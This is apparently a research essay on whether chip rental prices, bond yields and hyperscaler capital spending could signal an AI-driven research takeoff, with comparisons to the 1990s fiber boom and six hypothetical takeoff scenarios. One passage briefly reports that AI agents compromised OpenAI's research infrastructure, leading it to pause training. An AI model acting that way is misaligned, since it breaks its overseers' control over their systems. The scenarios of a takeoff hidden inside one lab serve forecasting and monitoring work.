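| First quarter 2024 | 5.78 | no data | 2.50–3.10 |
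| First quarter 2025 | 3.60 | 2.70–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 |
| July 2025 | 2.79 | 2.25–3.00 | 1.70–2.00 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
| February 2026 | 2.83 | sold out | 1.80–2.35 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | sold out | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | no data | sold out | 2.10–2.70 |

The midpoint of the range of one-year H100 rents fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and then rose 38%, to $2.35, by March. The rise is more striking because the H100 is an old chip, and rents on old chips normally fall as better ones arrive. If a new chip does three times the work of an H100 and anyone can rent one for $4.50 an hour, nobody should pay more than about $1.50 for the H100. Most of the industry expected H100 rents to drop considerably as Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, became available. One-year rents had fallen at about 26% a year between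 early 2024 and October 2025. If that decline had continued, the March rent would have been about $1.50, so the actual rent was more than 50% above trend.

Second Thoughts attributes the jump in rents on four-year-old H100s to demand large enough to use every available chip, old or new. An old chip's rent can rise like this only if buyers can't get enough new chips at the old price. SemiAnalysis reports that some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

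Other chips followed a similar course. In theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, the founder of the price tracker Silicon Data says rents fell across all chips in 2025, then rose 15% to 20% in the first part of 2026 for the A100 from 2020, the H100 and Blackwell's B200. Tunguz (2026) reports that the B200 rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later on an index from the marketplace Ornn. Its premium over the older H200 grew from $0.28 to $1.80, which implies that the H200's price also rose, by about 55%. Tunguz notes that the increase coincided with the release of new frontier models.

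The shortage did not reach the oldest hardware. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks posted prices from 75 providers. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median on-demand price rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest chips and from $1.35 to $1.60 for 2020–2023 chips, but fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for older ones. The mix of listings changes monthly, so part of the increase for the newest chips may come from providers adding more expensive models.

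Some of the rise in chip rents in early 2026 came from tighter supply. Server memory cost four to five times as much as a year earlier, and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned projects, which left fewer chips to rent. SemiAnalysis still attributes most of the rise to demand, especially for coding agents and for image and video generation. Higher server prices also raise capital spending without adding chips, so rents and spending can rise together for reasons unrelated to research.

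By late November, rents for AI chips were falling. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply, and about a week later its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said AI startups were quietly offering spare capacity. Parekh reports that Anthropic had handed back chips and that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. Restrictions on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips may also have freed some capacity for American labs. Just a month earlier, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had been doubling about every month, so rents can fall while automated research is growing very fast.

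### What the rental indices miss

Availability can change before price does. Providers of on-demand chips usually hold their price constant for long periods and let the share of chips in use vary, so SemiAnalysis considers utilization a better indicator of demand than price in this part of the market. In February 2026, on-demand H100s sold out while the composite index moved by a cent.

The way SemiAnalysis builds the composite index makes sudden price changes harder to see. It averages prices from many providers, giving the large clouds the most weight, and blends in its survey results gradually. It also rejects any input that jumps implausibly far in one step. These rules keep out errors, but they could also delay the index's response to a real jump.

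Advertised prices tend to lag behind privately negotiated ones. IntuitionLabs found that between August and October 2026, Amazon's cloud division raised its price for reserved blocks of H100 time by 15%, to $5.97 per chip-hour, and the provider Runpod raised its price by 21%, to $3.99. Within weeks, there were reports of falling rental prices. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the median advertised price at $3.53, almost 30% above the transaction index of $2.74. An observer who switched from the transaction index to advertised prices could mistake the difference for a surge.

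Outsiders can't see the prices AI labs pay for most of the chips they rent. The labs dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts, which can each cover tens of thousands of chips. Sometimes a hyperscaler signs the contract and passes the compute on to a lab. Chips that companies own and use themselves have no rental price.

SemiAnalysis regards one-year contracts as the most sensitive indicator of a tightening market, because they pick up demand that spills over from the largest buyers. In early 2026, labs were renting additional chips on shorter contracts and renewing leases on old H100s that would otherwise have gone back on the market. A lab in a takeoff would probably do both, but the index would show only the demand for chips, not who was renting them or why.

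Prices for future capacity could respond sooner, since a lab that expects to need chips in six months can reserve them now. Silicon Data publishes a "forward curve" of expected rents. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that on the April 2026 curve, long contracts were not always cheaper than on-demand rental, because some companies were willing to pay more than the current rate to secure chips for later.

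### Interest rates as a test of AI expectations

Financial prices can respond even faster, because a change in investors' expectations is enough to move them. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the best price to watch is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation). They consider two extreme outcomes, in which AI either raises world economic growth above 30% a year or drives humanity extinct.

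People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. In both cases lenders demand a higher rate. A standard textbook formula puts the real interest rate at

*r* = ρ + γ*g* + δ,

where ρ is people's impatience, *g* is expected growth in consumption, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. If γ is one and expected growth rises from 2% to 30%, the real interest rate rises by 28 percentage points.

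Long-term bonds would react much less if investors thought such an outcome merely possible. Suppose they assign a probability *p* to AI making money worthless to them within 30 years, through either extinction or extreme abundance. A bond that pays out in 30 years then loses a share *p* of its value, and its annual yield rises by about −ln(1 − *p*)/30. A probability of 10% raises the yield by only 0.35 percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary movements, and a probability of 50% raises it by 2.3 points.

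Chow and colleagues find that higher real interest rates have tended to precede faster growth in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada over periods of 10 to 20 years. They find similar results in data from 89 countries, using surveys to estimate expected inflation. But none of these countries has grown at close to 30% a year, so the evidence supports the direction of the effect in normal times better than its size in a takeoff.

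In the original version of the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish inferred from low 30- to 50-year real rates that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) took the first view and described a one-year real rate of 1.2% as utterly at odds with artificial general intelligence within 20 years. But a one-year rate is weak evidence about the following nineteen years. The 30-year rate, then 1.6%, was more relevant.

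Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of economic growth on interest rates depends on the kind of growth. If growth only meant more of what people already buy, an extra dollar would matter less to them in the future. But growth can also bring new things to buy. People who expected AI to produce an expensive treatment for aging might save more to pay for it, which would push rates down.

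### Bond yields around model releases

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined how US government bond yields moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation does not explain all of the fall.

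To check whether chance could explain the result, they drew random dates from the same years 5,000 times and measured how yields moved around those dates. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, the p-value was 0.039 for a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release and 0.132 for a window of 30. A second test, which shifts the yield data in time, gave p-values of 0.080 and 0.150 for the same windows. The longer windows overlap heavily because 16 of the 30 dates fall in 2025. The evidence for a real effect is moderate.

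They also used Metaculus, a forecasting website, to separate good news about AI progress from bad. The forecast date for general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the first group, and the fall was statistically significant only there. Investors thus seem to have responded to faster AI progress, but yields moved in the opposite direction from what Chow and colleagues predict.

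In the simplest model, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or else lowered the annual probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Neither is an obvious reaction to better AI. Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations. The gains from AI might go to wealthy people who save most of them, or holders of safe bonds might expect to lose out even as the economy grows. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that investors expected AI to improve the US government's finances, which would make its bonds safer. But in an earlier 2025 version, which covered only releases from 2023 and 2024, Andrews and Farboodi reported that corporate bond yields also fell, which safer government finances alone don't obviously explain.

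Whether the model is open or closed may matter too. A follow-up by Björkegren, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download.

The uncertain direction is a serious problem for anyone watching for a takeoff, because either a sharp fall or a sharp rise in yields could mean that investors expected faster AI progress. The response to a single release would also be hard to pick out, because the effect is an average over many releases and a tenth of a point is an ordinary movement over two months.

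### Why investors might miss a takeoff

Bond and share prices can reflect a takeoff only if investors know about it and trade on it. Many may know too little, because a lab's public releases trail its internal models and its research pace is even harder to judge from outside.

Investors who do know may be unable to bet enough to move prices. To profit from a rise in interest rates, an investor can borrow long-term bonds, sell them, and buy them back after their price falls. If 30-year yields rise by one percentage point, a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years loses about a quarter of its value. But if yields fall first, the investor has to put up more collateral and may have to close the bet before it pays off. A few well-informed funds would also struggle to move a market as large as the US government bond market.

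Betting on an intelligence explosion may not be worthwhile even for an investor who is certain it will happen. Profits would be useless after extinction and worth little in extreme abundance. The investor gains only if other investors come to agree while there is still time to spend the money, and a takeoff lasting a few months would leave little time.

Share prices are harder to interpret than bond prices. Chow and colleagues point out that faster growth raises companies' future profits but also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them, so share prices could rise or fall. Fear of extinction would lower them. Nvidia's record fall in January 2025 showed that investors can also misjudge the effect on chip demand.

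Even clear evidence of scarcity may not raise share prices. In spring 2026, while rents were climbing, shares in the chip-rental companies CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN were near the bottom of their range for the past 6 to 12 months. SemiAnalysis thought investors were too attached to the idea of an eventual glut. The reports of unsold servers that November suggest the investors were partly right. A rental company's share price depends on rents over many years, so it can stay low through a shortage that investors expect to end.

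### What insiders could do with their knowledge

A lab's employees would be the first to know that research was speeding up, but there are few ways for what they know to affect share prices. OpenAI is still private, and Google's and Meta's share prices also depend on advertising and other large businesses. Anthropic's shares have traded only since November, so there is hardly any record of how they respond to news.

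US law generally forbids employees from trading their employer's shares on important information that the public doesn't have, and it can also cover trades in a supplier's or partner's shares. Some people might trade anyway or leak information to investors. Andrews and Farboodi find that yields start to fall 10 to 15 days before a model's release, and they note that outside experts sometimes had early access. METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. But it seems unlikely that a few testers moved the government bond market, and rumors or chance could produce the same pattern.

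The lab itself can act on what it knows more easily by renting chips. If its managers expect each chip to become much more valuable, they can sign long contracts at today's rents before cloud companies learn why. Cloud companies would see the orders and might raise their prices, so inside knowledge could affect rents before it affected share prices.

### Which prices could reveal a takeoff

One-year rents on chips that are a few years old and the price of reserving capacity for later look like the most useful early signals. Both could rise within weeks of a lab starting to bid for more compute, before the extra demand appeared in any company's capital spending. Early 2026 fits this order without proving it. One-year H100 rents rose by about a third between January and March, while the hyperscalers with firm forecasts raised their budgets for the year by about 10% between January and July.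 But customers' demand for agents and the cost of memory explain much of both increases.

Long-term interest rates would provide additional evidence of a takeoff only if many investors came to believe in it, and investors can't react to a software advance that is kept private.

Rents may not move either if a lab uses chips it already has. A lab that switches 50,000 chips from experiments to research agents doesn't sign a contract or bid for chips. Each chip might then be worth $57 an hour to the lab, which is the break-even rent for a chip that does a whole researcher's work. But the market rent depends on what the next customer will pay for the next available chip. Rents would start to respond when the lab sought more chips or stopped renting out its spare ones.

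## How can takeoff-driven spending be told apart from an investment boom?

Rising compute rents and budgets show that companies want more compute, but not why. Apart from ordinary customer demand, there are three main explanations. Labs may want more chips because AI systems already do valuable research. Companies may be building data centers in advance because they have good reason to expect AI to do such research in a few years. Or companies and investors may be copying one another, each treating the others' purchases as evidence that chips are a good investment. Spending can be a sign that a takeoff is under way only if AI is already doing the research.

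Economists call this an identification problem, because the same data fit several causes. More data of the same kind wouldn't solve it, since ten record quarters of capital spending in a row would fit all three explanations, just as a single record quarter does.

Copying is especially misleading because it can make one company's judgment look like several. Suppose a cloud company sees promising results at a lab and adds $20 billion to its budget. Three rivals that haven't seen the results assume the first company knows something, and each adds $20 billion too. An observer sees four companies spend an extra $80 billion, but only one of them had any evidence. Each decision may still be sensible if falling behind would cost more than a half-empty data center.

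### The telecoms build-out of the late 1990s

The closest precedent with good data is the rush to build fiber-optic networks for the internet. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) traces the boom to changes in technology and regulation. It began in 1997 and turned into a bust in 2000. The table's U.S. figures come from Doms, *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*.

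| Measure | Early figure | Figure for 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by listed telecoms companies | $47 billion (1995) | $121 billion |
| Route miles of fiber | 143,000 (1996) | 320,000 |
| Companies with nationwide fiber networks | 4 (1990) | 10 |
| Capacity of the best equipment for one fiber | 20 gigabits per second (1996) | 400 gigabits per second |

By 2002 capital spending had dropped to $49 billion, almost back to its 1995 level, and WorldCom, Global Crossing and many smaller companies had gone bankrupt.

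Better equipment made the overbuilding worse. Over four years, route miles rose 2.2-fold and the capacity of each fiber with the best equipment rose 20-fold, so the network's potential capacity rose about 45-fold. Internet traffic roughly doubled each year, growing about 16-fold over the same period. As with AI software, an efficiency gain let existing hardware do far more work just as companies were buying more of it.

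Some companies overbuilt even though their traffic forecasts were sound. In a message to NANOG, a mailing list for network engineers, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko recalled that Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, had correctly assumed that traffic would double about once a year. But the company also assumed that rivals would struggle to get the special fiber, ships and permits, and many rivals got them. Doms describes a similar race on land, where each company hoped to finish its network first. By 2000, Chicago and Minneapolis each had twenty long-haul carriers, up from about five in 1990.

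### How much capacity lay idle

In March 2001 the investment bank Merrill Lynch estimated that US networks used 3% of their active capacity on average, and that carriers had "lit" 35% of their fiber, meaning they had connected it to equipment that sends signals. *Is too much fiber not enough?* (Hardy, 2002) explains that carriers build for the busiest moments, that new networks are supposed to start out mostly empty, and that a national average combines full routes with empty ones. Even the long-run average use was only 15%. Many people were therefore wrong to take the 3% estimate to mean that 97% of the network was useless.

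Merrill Lynch's 2002 report, which also counted backup capacity, put average use at 10.7% of capacity. OFS Fitel, a fiber manufacturer, assumed that peak traffic was ten times the average, so peaks would need 107% of available capacity, and it predicted a shortage by winter. Merrill Lynch thought peaks were five or six times the average, which implies that they used 54% to 64% of capacity, below the 70% at which network planners usually add more. The same measurement therefore supported forecasts of both shortage and surplus, depending on the ratio of peak to average traffic, which nobody had measured well. Doms was still describing a glut two years later.

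*Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* separates the fiber routes that carriers owned from those they swapped with or leased to one another. Growth looks much more moderate without the shared routes, and the study finds excessive entry only in the swaps and leases, not in physical building. Shared routes were counted in more than one company's network, so adding up the networks overstated how much fiber was in the ground. But even moderate building can produce idle capacity if each fiber can suddenly carry 20 times as much.

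### The data that exposed the gap

Spending data gave no warning, because they rose until the bust began. The warning came from measurements of traffic.

The case for building fiber networks rested on the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. The head of Level 3, a large fiber company, told financial analysts in 2000 that this proved supply could not keep up with demand. According to Laser Focus World, a later industry report traced the claim to a 1997 press release from WorldCom and a 1998 report from the US Department of Commerce. The government report took its figures from a company's white paper, which relied partly on WorldCom. The evidence in both sources therefore came largely from WorldCom, which sold network capacity.

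Coffman and Odlyzko's *The size and growth rate of the Internet* had already put growth at about 100% a year in October 1998, well over a year before the crash. Simple arithmetic also ruled out the popular claim that traffic was doubling every three months. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* calculates that if traffic had doubled that fast from its known level at the end of 1994, each user would have had to receive 1.5 million bits per second around the clock by the end of 2000, even assuming a generous 500 million users. Most users had modems that could receive only 28,000 bits per second.

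On one well-measured link, from the United States to the Swiss academic network, traffic grew 88% a year between May 1996 and February 2001, while capacity grew 165% a year. At those rates, the share of capacity in use fell by about four fifths over the period. Some of the spare capacity was worth paying for, because a less heavily used link responds faster. Odlyzko notes that people also buy fast computers and leave them idle more than 99% of the time.

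Another approach is to ask what buyers would have to believe for their spending to make sense. McCarthy does this for the telephone industry in *What Investment Patterns across Equipment and Industries Tell Us*. The industry usually invested 15% to 20% of the value of its equipment each year, but in 2000 it invested almost 33%. To justify that, its real profits would have had to grow by 8.7% to 10.1% a year from then on, compared with about 3.5% before. McCarthy considers such growth extraordinary for a mature industry.

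*Growth of the Internet*, by Coffman and Odlyzko, dates the crash to when investors realized that capacity greatly exceeded traffic. The evidence had been public for some time, but most investors had preferred a more exciting number.

### How companies are paying for AI in 2026

The AI build-out has been faster than the telecoms build-out, in which spending took five years to rise 2.6-fold. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent 84% as much as in all of 2024, or more than three times the 2024 rate.

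Until recently they could easily pay for this out of their own income. Fitzgerald reports that their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Higher spending, rather than a weaker business, caused most of the fall. In the third quarter, the four companies' capital spending was about $96 billion higher than a year before, and their free cash flow was about $88 billion lower. Google's figure also included a fine and the cost of building up stocks of AI systems to sell.

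Borrowing has filled part of the gap. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is more than double the 2025 total and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. With chipmakers and data-center operators included, the industry is borrowing more than the British government. Dina (2026), in *‘Not everybody always wins’*, reports an earlier Bank figure, from October, of about $450 billion of AI debt, which probably covers this wider group.

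The Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, including leases, purchase commitments and guarantees as well as debt (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). This figure measures what the companies have promised, not what they expect to lose.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one place is now more likely to spread. "Circular" refers to deals in which suppliers help to fund their customers. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab. The lab uses the money to rent compute from a cloud company, which spends the rent on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, although nobody outside the circle has bought anything. Microsoft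 and OpenAI have a simpler version of this arrangement, since Microsoft invests in OpenAI and is also one of its main suppliers.

Such a deal can be sound, since a supplier may know its customer's prospects better than a bank does. But it makes sales a weaker sign of demand, just as swapped fiber made networks look larger than they were.

Investors became nervous before the Bank published its warning. The PHLX index of chip stocks fell by a quarter over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026), and Xinhua reported another fall in technology shares on December 4. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributes the worst day, November 5, to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and possible limits on building data centers, none of which is about how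 fast AI research is going.

### Evidence of real demand

Customers are paying far more for AI than before. Besides the 13.6-fold rise in Anthropic's sales, Miller reports strong growth in October at Alphabet's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, and Amazon told investors that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

Suppose the four hyperscalers spend $730 billion in 2026, with 65% going to equipment that lasts six years and 35% to buildings that last twenty. The assets would lose about $92 billion of value a year. If investors also want a 10% return, the year's purchases must earn about $165 billion a year after power, staff and other running costs. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was $46 billion at an annual rate, before any costs. The spending therefore depends on a forecast of much larger sales, although growth at recent rates could produce them within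 a few years.

AI chips were in short supply for much of 2026, unlike fiber during the telecoms boom, when most of it was unlit. But reports of shortages deserve some caution. *Is Fiber Glut Real?* describes a study by the consultancy TeleChoice and its largest telecoms client, the carrier Williams Communications. The study found that more than 63% of routes between major US cities were at or near capacity, but it reached that figure partly by leaving out unlit fiber. The shortage of AI chips also seemed to be easing by late November 2026.

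Strong revenue makes it less likely that companies are only copying one another. It is weak evidence that a takeoff has begun, because sales of coding agents would bring in the same revenue whether or not AI was speeding up research at the labs.

### Why a crash would not rule out a takeoff

A collapse in spending would show that investors had expected too much profit too soon. The technology could still keep improving, as it did after 2000. Telecoms spending fell by 60% in two years while traffic at least doubled, based on growth estimates of about 50% to 100% a year. The best fiber equipment quadrupled its capacity between 2000 and 2004. Doms points out that US labor productivity grew faster after the bust than during the boom.

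Hardy suggests that carriers cut their spending more because they lacked money than because they needed less capacity. Investors believed there was a glut, so a company that kept building would have looked reckless even if its network was filling up. AI companies could face the same pressure. A hyperscaler might cancel a data center to protect its share price while a lab was asking for more chips.

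Chips also stay in use after their owners fail. The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. If buyers had bought 60% fewer chips the next year, the stock would still have grown by about a quarter, ignoring retirements. A bankrupt owner's creditors would rent out its chips at almost any price that covered the electricity, so a lab with cash could get more compute for research than during the boom. Better software could also set off a crash if investors concluded, as they did after DeepSeek's release, that AI companies would need fewer chips.

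A crash could still prevent or delay a takeoff. Investors supply most of the labs' budgets, and a lab that can't raise money may have to give up chips it needs for experiments. This matters most if compute tightly limits research. A crash is therefore better evidence about whether labs can afford a future takeoff than about whether one has started. The Bank of England's November report describes both repeated swings in investors' expectations and continued growth in the capabilities of the most advanced AI.

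### Tests that separate the explanations

An observer could look at five things besides total spending. The entries in the table are tendencies, and real cases would be less clear.

| Test | AI already speeds up research | Companies build on a sound forecast | Companies copy one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of installed chips | Almost full, including old chips | Some new capacity waits for demand | Idle capacity keeps growing |
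| Revenue per unit of compute | May fall as research takes chips from customers | Falls, then recovers | Falls and stays low |
| Who bears the risk | Labs and others who can see the research | Companies that can afford to wait | Lenders and landlords who can't see it |
| Order of events | Research gains, then orders | Orders, then research gains | Orders follow rivals' orders |
| Compute for the lab's own research | Rises sharply | Rises with the fleet | Rises with the fleet, if at all |

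Idle chips are a stronger sign of overbuilding than idle fiber. Engineers design fiber to last 25 or 30 years, and an extra strand costs little once the trench is open, so it can make sense to bury far more than anyone needs yet. Google writes off its servers over six years, and on that schedule a company that leaves chips idle for a year loses a sixth of their useful life. A lab would also have work for all its chips during a takeoff. But full use doesn't point to a takeoff by itself, because customers' work can keep the chips busy too.

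Revenue per unit of compute is hard to interpret alone. Suppose a lab uses half its chips for customers and half for research. If it moves chips to research until only 30% serve customers, and revenue falls in proportion, its revenue per chip drops by 40%. Revenue per chip also drops by 40% if the lab leaves the chips where they are but loses 40% of its customers' business. All the chips are busy in the first case, while 20% are idle in the second, so an observer also needs to know what share of the chips is in use, which labs rarely publish.

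This ratio can vary widely. OpenAI took in roughly 54 cents for each dollar it spent on compute in 2024, while Anthropic took in about $2.07 in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI was spending most of its compute budget on research at the time, so its low ratio could have been mistaken for a sign that it had too many chips.

It helps to know who bears the risk, because some investors know more than others. A lab that signs a contract it can't cancel is betting its survival on its own view of its research. A lender who buys a 5% bond, by contrast, earns the same 5% whether AI turns out to be a decent business or automates all research, so the lender mainly cares whether the borrower can repay. Hyperscalers can repay out of advertising, shopping and ordinary cloud services, so their $305 billion of bonds is evidence that lenders trust them but hardly any evidence that lenders expect a takeoff.

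Comparing companies is the easiest way to judge the order of events. If one lab's research suddenly speeds up, orders should rise first at that lab and its suppliers. If companies are copying each other's spending, it should rise almost everywhere, including at companies whose AI hasn't improved much. Doms divides the telecoms industry into five segments, from mobile networks to long-haul fiber, and all five raised their spending between 1997 and 2000 and cut it sharply by 2002. This test is weak because rivals might copy a lab's spending within weeks of a real breakthrough, and spending would then rise almost everywhere even though the first lab had good reason to spend.

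The reasons companies give for their spending are less helpful. Fitzgerald counts how often executives mention superintelligence when they discuss their results, and in October no one at Amazon or Google did. That fits an ordinary boom in cloud computing, but executives who expected a takeoff would have good reasons not to tell investors and rivals.

The most direct evidence is how much compute a lab uses for its own research and what that research produces. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish how they divide their research spending, how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The share of advances would be the most informative, since research agents can use many chips without discovering much. Labs that want to sell shares have an incentive to exaggerate all of these figures, so figures checked by an outside evaluator would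 be more credible.

### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule shows how much each kind of evidence should change an observer's mind. All the probabilities here are invented for illustration. Suppose the observer starts with a 10% probability that a takeoff is under way and a 90% probability that there is only an investment boom. Strong growth in spending has a probability of 0.6 in a takeoff and 0.5 in a boom. After seeing it, the observer should put the probability of a takeoff at

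(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.06 / 0.51 ≈ 12%.

Spending growth barely changes the probability of a takeoff because it is almost as likely without one. The table repeats the calculation for other evidence, starting from 10% each time. The "research sign" could be a sharp rise in the compute a lab gives its research agents, together with faster progress inside the lab.

| Evidence | Probability in a takeoff | Probability in a boom | Updated probability of a takeoff |
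|---|---|---|---|
| Strong spending growth | 0.6 | 0.5 | 12% |
| The research sign appears | 0.5 | 0.1 | 36% |
| The research sign does not appear | 0.5 | 0.9 | 6% |
| Chip shares crash | 0.15 | 0.2 | 8% |

The research sign more than triples the probability of a takeoff, but a boom without a takeoff is still more likely. If the observer also sees strong spending, and the sign and the spending are independent given either explanation, the probability of a takeoff rises by only four points, to 40%.

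The same contracts and the same rivalry drive spending from one quarter to the next, so a tenth strong quarter adds very little evidence to the first. Applying the spending figure again every quarter would treat the ten quarters as independent evidence and mistakenly raise the probability from 10% to 41%.

The result for the research sign depends heavily on how often the sign would appear in an ordinary boom. If labs eager to impress investors would report such a rise in 30% of booms instead of 10%, the sign would raise the probability of a takeoff only to about 16%.

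## Which takeoffs would spending data detect, and which would they miss?

Whether a takeoff shows up in spending data depends on where its compute comes from and who pays for it. Six hypothetical cases cover most of the possibilities. Each begins on January 5, so the hyperscalers report their quarterly results about 16, 29 and 42 weeks later.

Suppose an observer can't tell a change of less than 10% in hyperscaler spending from ordinary variation. The four largest hyperscalers spend about $210 billion a quarter, so a change smaller than $21 billion would go unnoticed. As estimated earlier, 20% more compute for OpenAI would require about $30 billion of purchases. On that basis, one lab would have to exceed its planned compute by about 14%, with every delivery in the same quarter, for the observer to notice a change in total spending.

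### A fast explosion inside one lab

The lab moves chips from experiments to research agents within weeks, and better software then lets the same chips do more research. It signs no new contracts, so chip rents and its suppliers' guidance don't change. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, the accelerating phase ends in early April, about three weeks before the first-quarter results. By then the lab's software has improved roughly 250-fold, or about eight doublings.

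The lab may well order more chips afterward, which could raise guidance in July and recorded spending in the fall or winter. By then, the lab will probably have released a product that reveals more than its purchases do.

A lab's spending depends little on how it uses its chips, as OpenAI's experience in July 2026 shows. After discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. The compute it used for reinforcement learning fell sharply. But OpenAI rents mostly on long contracts, so its bill probably hardly changed, and neither the pause nor the restart would have shown up in its suppliers' capital spending.

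Spending data would therefore miss this takeoff while it was happening. This assumes that research labor can easily replace experimental compute. If it can't, the lab would be bidding for chips within weeks. A slower explosion would also be easier to detect, because the agents would eventually need more chips than the lab could spare.

### An explosion that reaches customers

If the lab sells each improvement as soon as it has one, outsiders can test the new models on the day of release. They might see a major advance every month from a lab that used to make two a year, which would be better evidence of a takeoff than any spending figure.

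Customers' use of the models would change within days, and rents might change within weeks, but not necessarily upward. Cheaper AI could raise or lower spending on compute to serve customers, depending on the price elasticity of demand, and businesses need time to find uses for better models. Guidance in April could therefore go up or down, and recorded spending might not rise until the fall or later.

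An observer could easily mistake the early months of a software-driven takeoff for a glut of chips. Each chip would serve more customers, token prices would fall, and some companies might offer spare capacity for rent. The takeoff would probably show up in spending data only later, if customers found enough new uses for AI.

This conclusion depends on customers responding slowly. If a model could take over whole jobs without any reorganization, demand for it might use all the available chips at once. Chip rents would then jump within weeks, and the hyperscalers would have reason to raise their capital spending guidance in April.

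### A takeoff short of compute

If experiments are the bottleneck, the lab has to find more chips almost immediately. It renews leases on old chips and signs shorter contracts than usual, and rents on one-year leases rise in January or February. Its suppliers' commitments and guidance rise in late April, and their recorded spending might start rising in October.

The shortage also gives outsiders more time. When experimental compute limits the speed of research, a lab that triples that compute every year doubles its research speed about every seven and a half months, so at least two sets of quarterly results come out between doublings.

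Total spending may still not rise above trend, because a lab can take chips from other users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute more than quadrupled, from 386,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 1.7 million in 2025. The world's stock of compute tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's share grew by about half. Compute contracts and rental prices would show such a shift sooner than the hyperscalers' combined budgets would.

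Spending data would catch this case more reliably than any other in which only software improves, assuming the lab has money and suppliers have chips to sell. If chips are sold out, rents rise without extra purchases. If the lab can't raise money, the takeoff slows and leaves hardly any trace. The most likely mistake would be to attribute the shortage to customers, which would be a reasonable guess after early 2026.

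### A takeoff that speeds up chipmaking

AI systems that design better chips, or better ways to make them, act on the world through factories. In the model that Davidson and colleagues presented in 2025, a dollar of investment buys compute in proportion to the quality of the chips on sale:

change in compute = chip quality × spending on chips − compute that wears out.

Recorded spending measures only one factor in the first term. If chip buyers keep their budgets flat for a year while compute per dollar triples, they buy three times as much compute as the year before, but someone looking only at spending would conclude that the boom had ended.

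The earliest signs would probably come from companies that supply chip factories. Chipmakers have to order equipment and build factories before they can sell many more chips, so equipment orders should rise before the hyperscalers' spending does. Power companies would also have to expand.

Spending data should detect this takeoff while it is under way, mainly because it would take so long. The simulation by Davidson and colleagues in which growth becomes explosive lasts up to six years, enough for about two dozen quarterly reports. The early years might look like an ordinary investment boom, but quarterly sales of computing power would help distinguish the two. This conclusion assumes that the takeoff requires new factories. If existing factories could make much better chips from new designs alone, spending might stay flat, and the change would appear only in data on chip performance and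 prices.

### An acceleration in research skills alone

A lab's AI might become very good at improving algorithms without becoming much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for this. Let the strength of the research loop be the percentage by which the flow of new improvements rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. Algorithmic progress accelerates if the strength is above one. Broad skills accelerate only if

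strength of the loop + change in the effect of efficiency on broad skills > 1.

If the strength is 1.2, but each 1% gain in efficiency weakens its effect on broad skills by 0.3%, the sum is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. Algorithmic progress then accelerates while progress in broad skills slows down.

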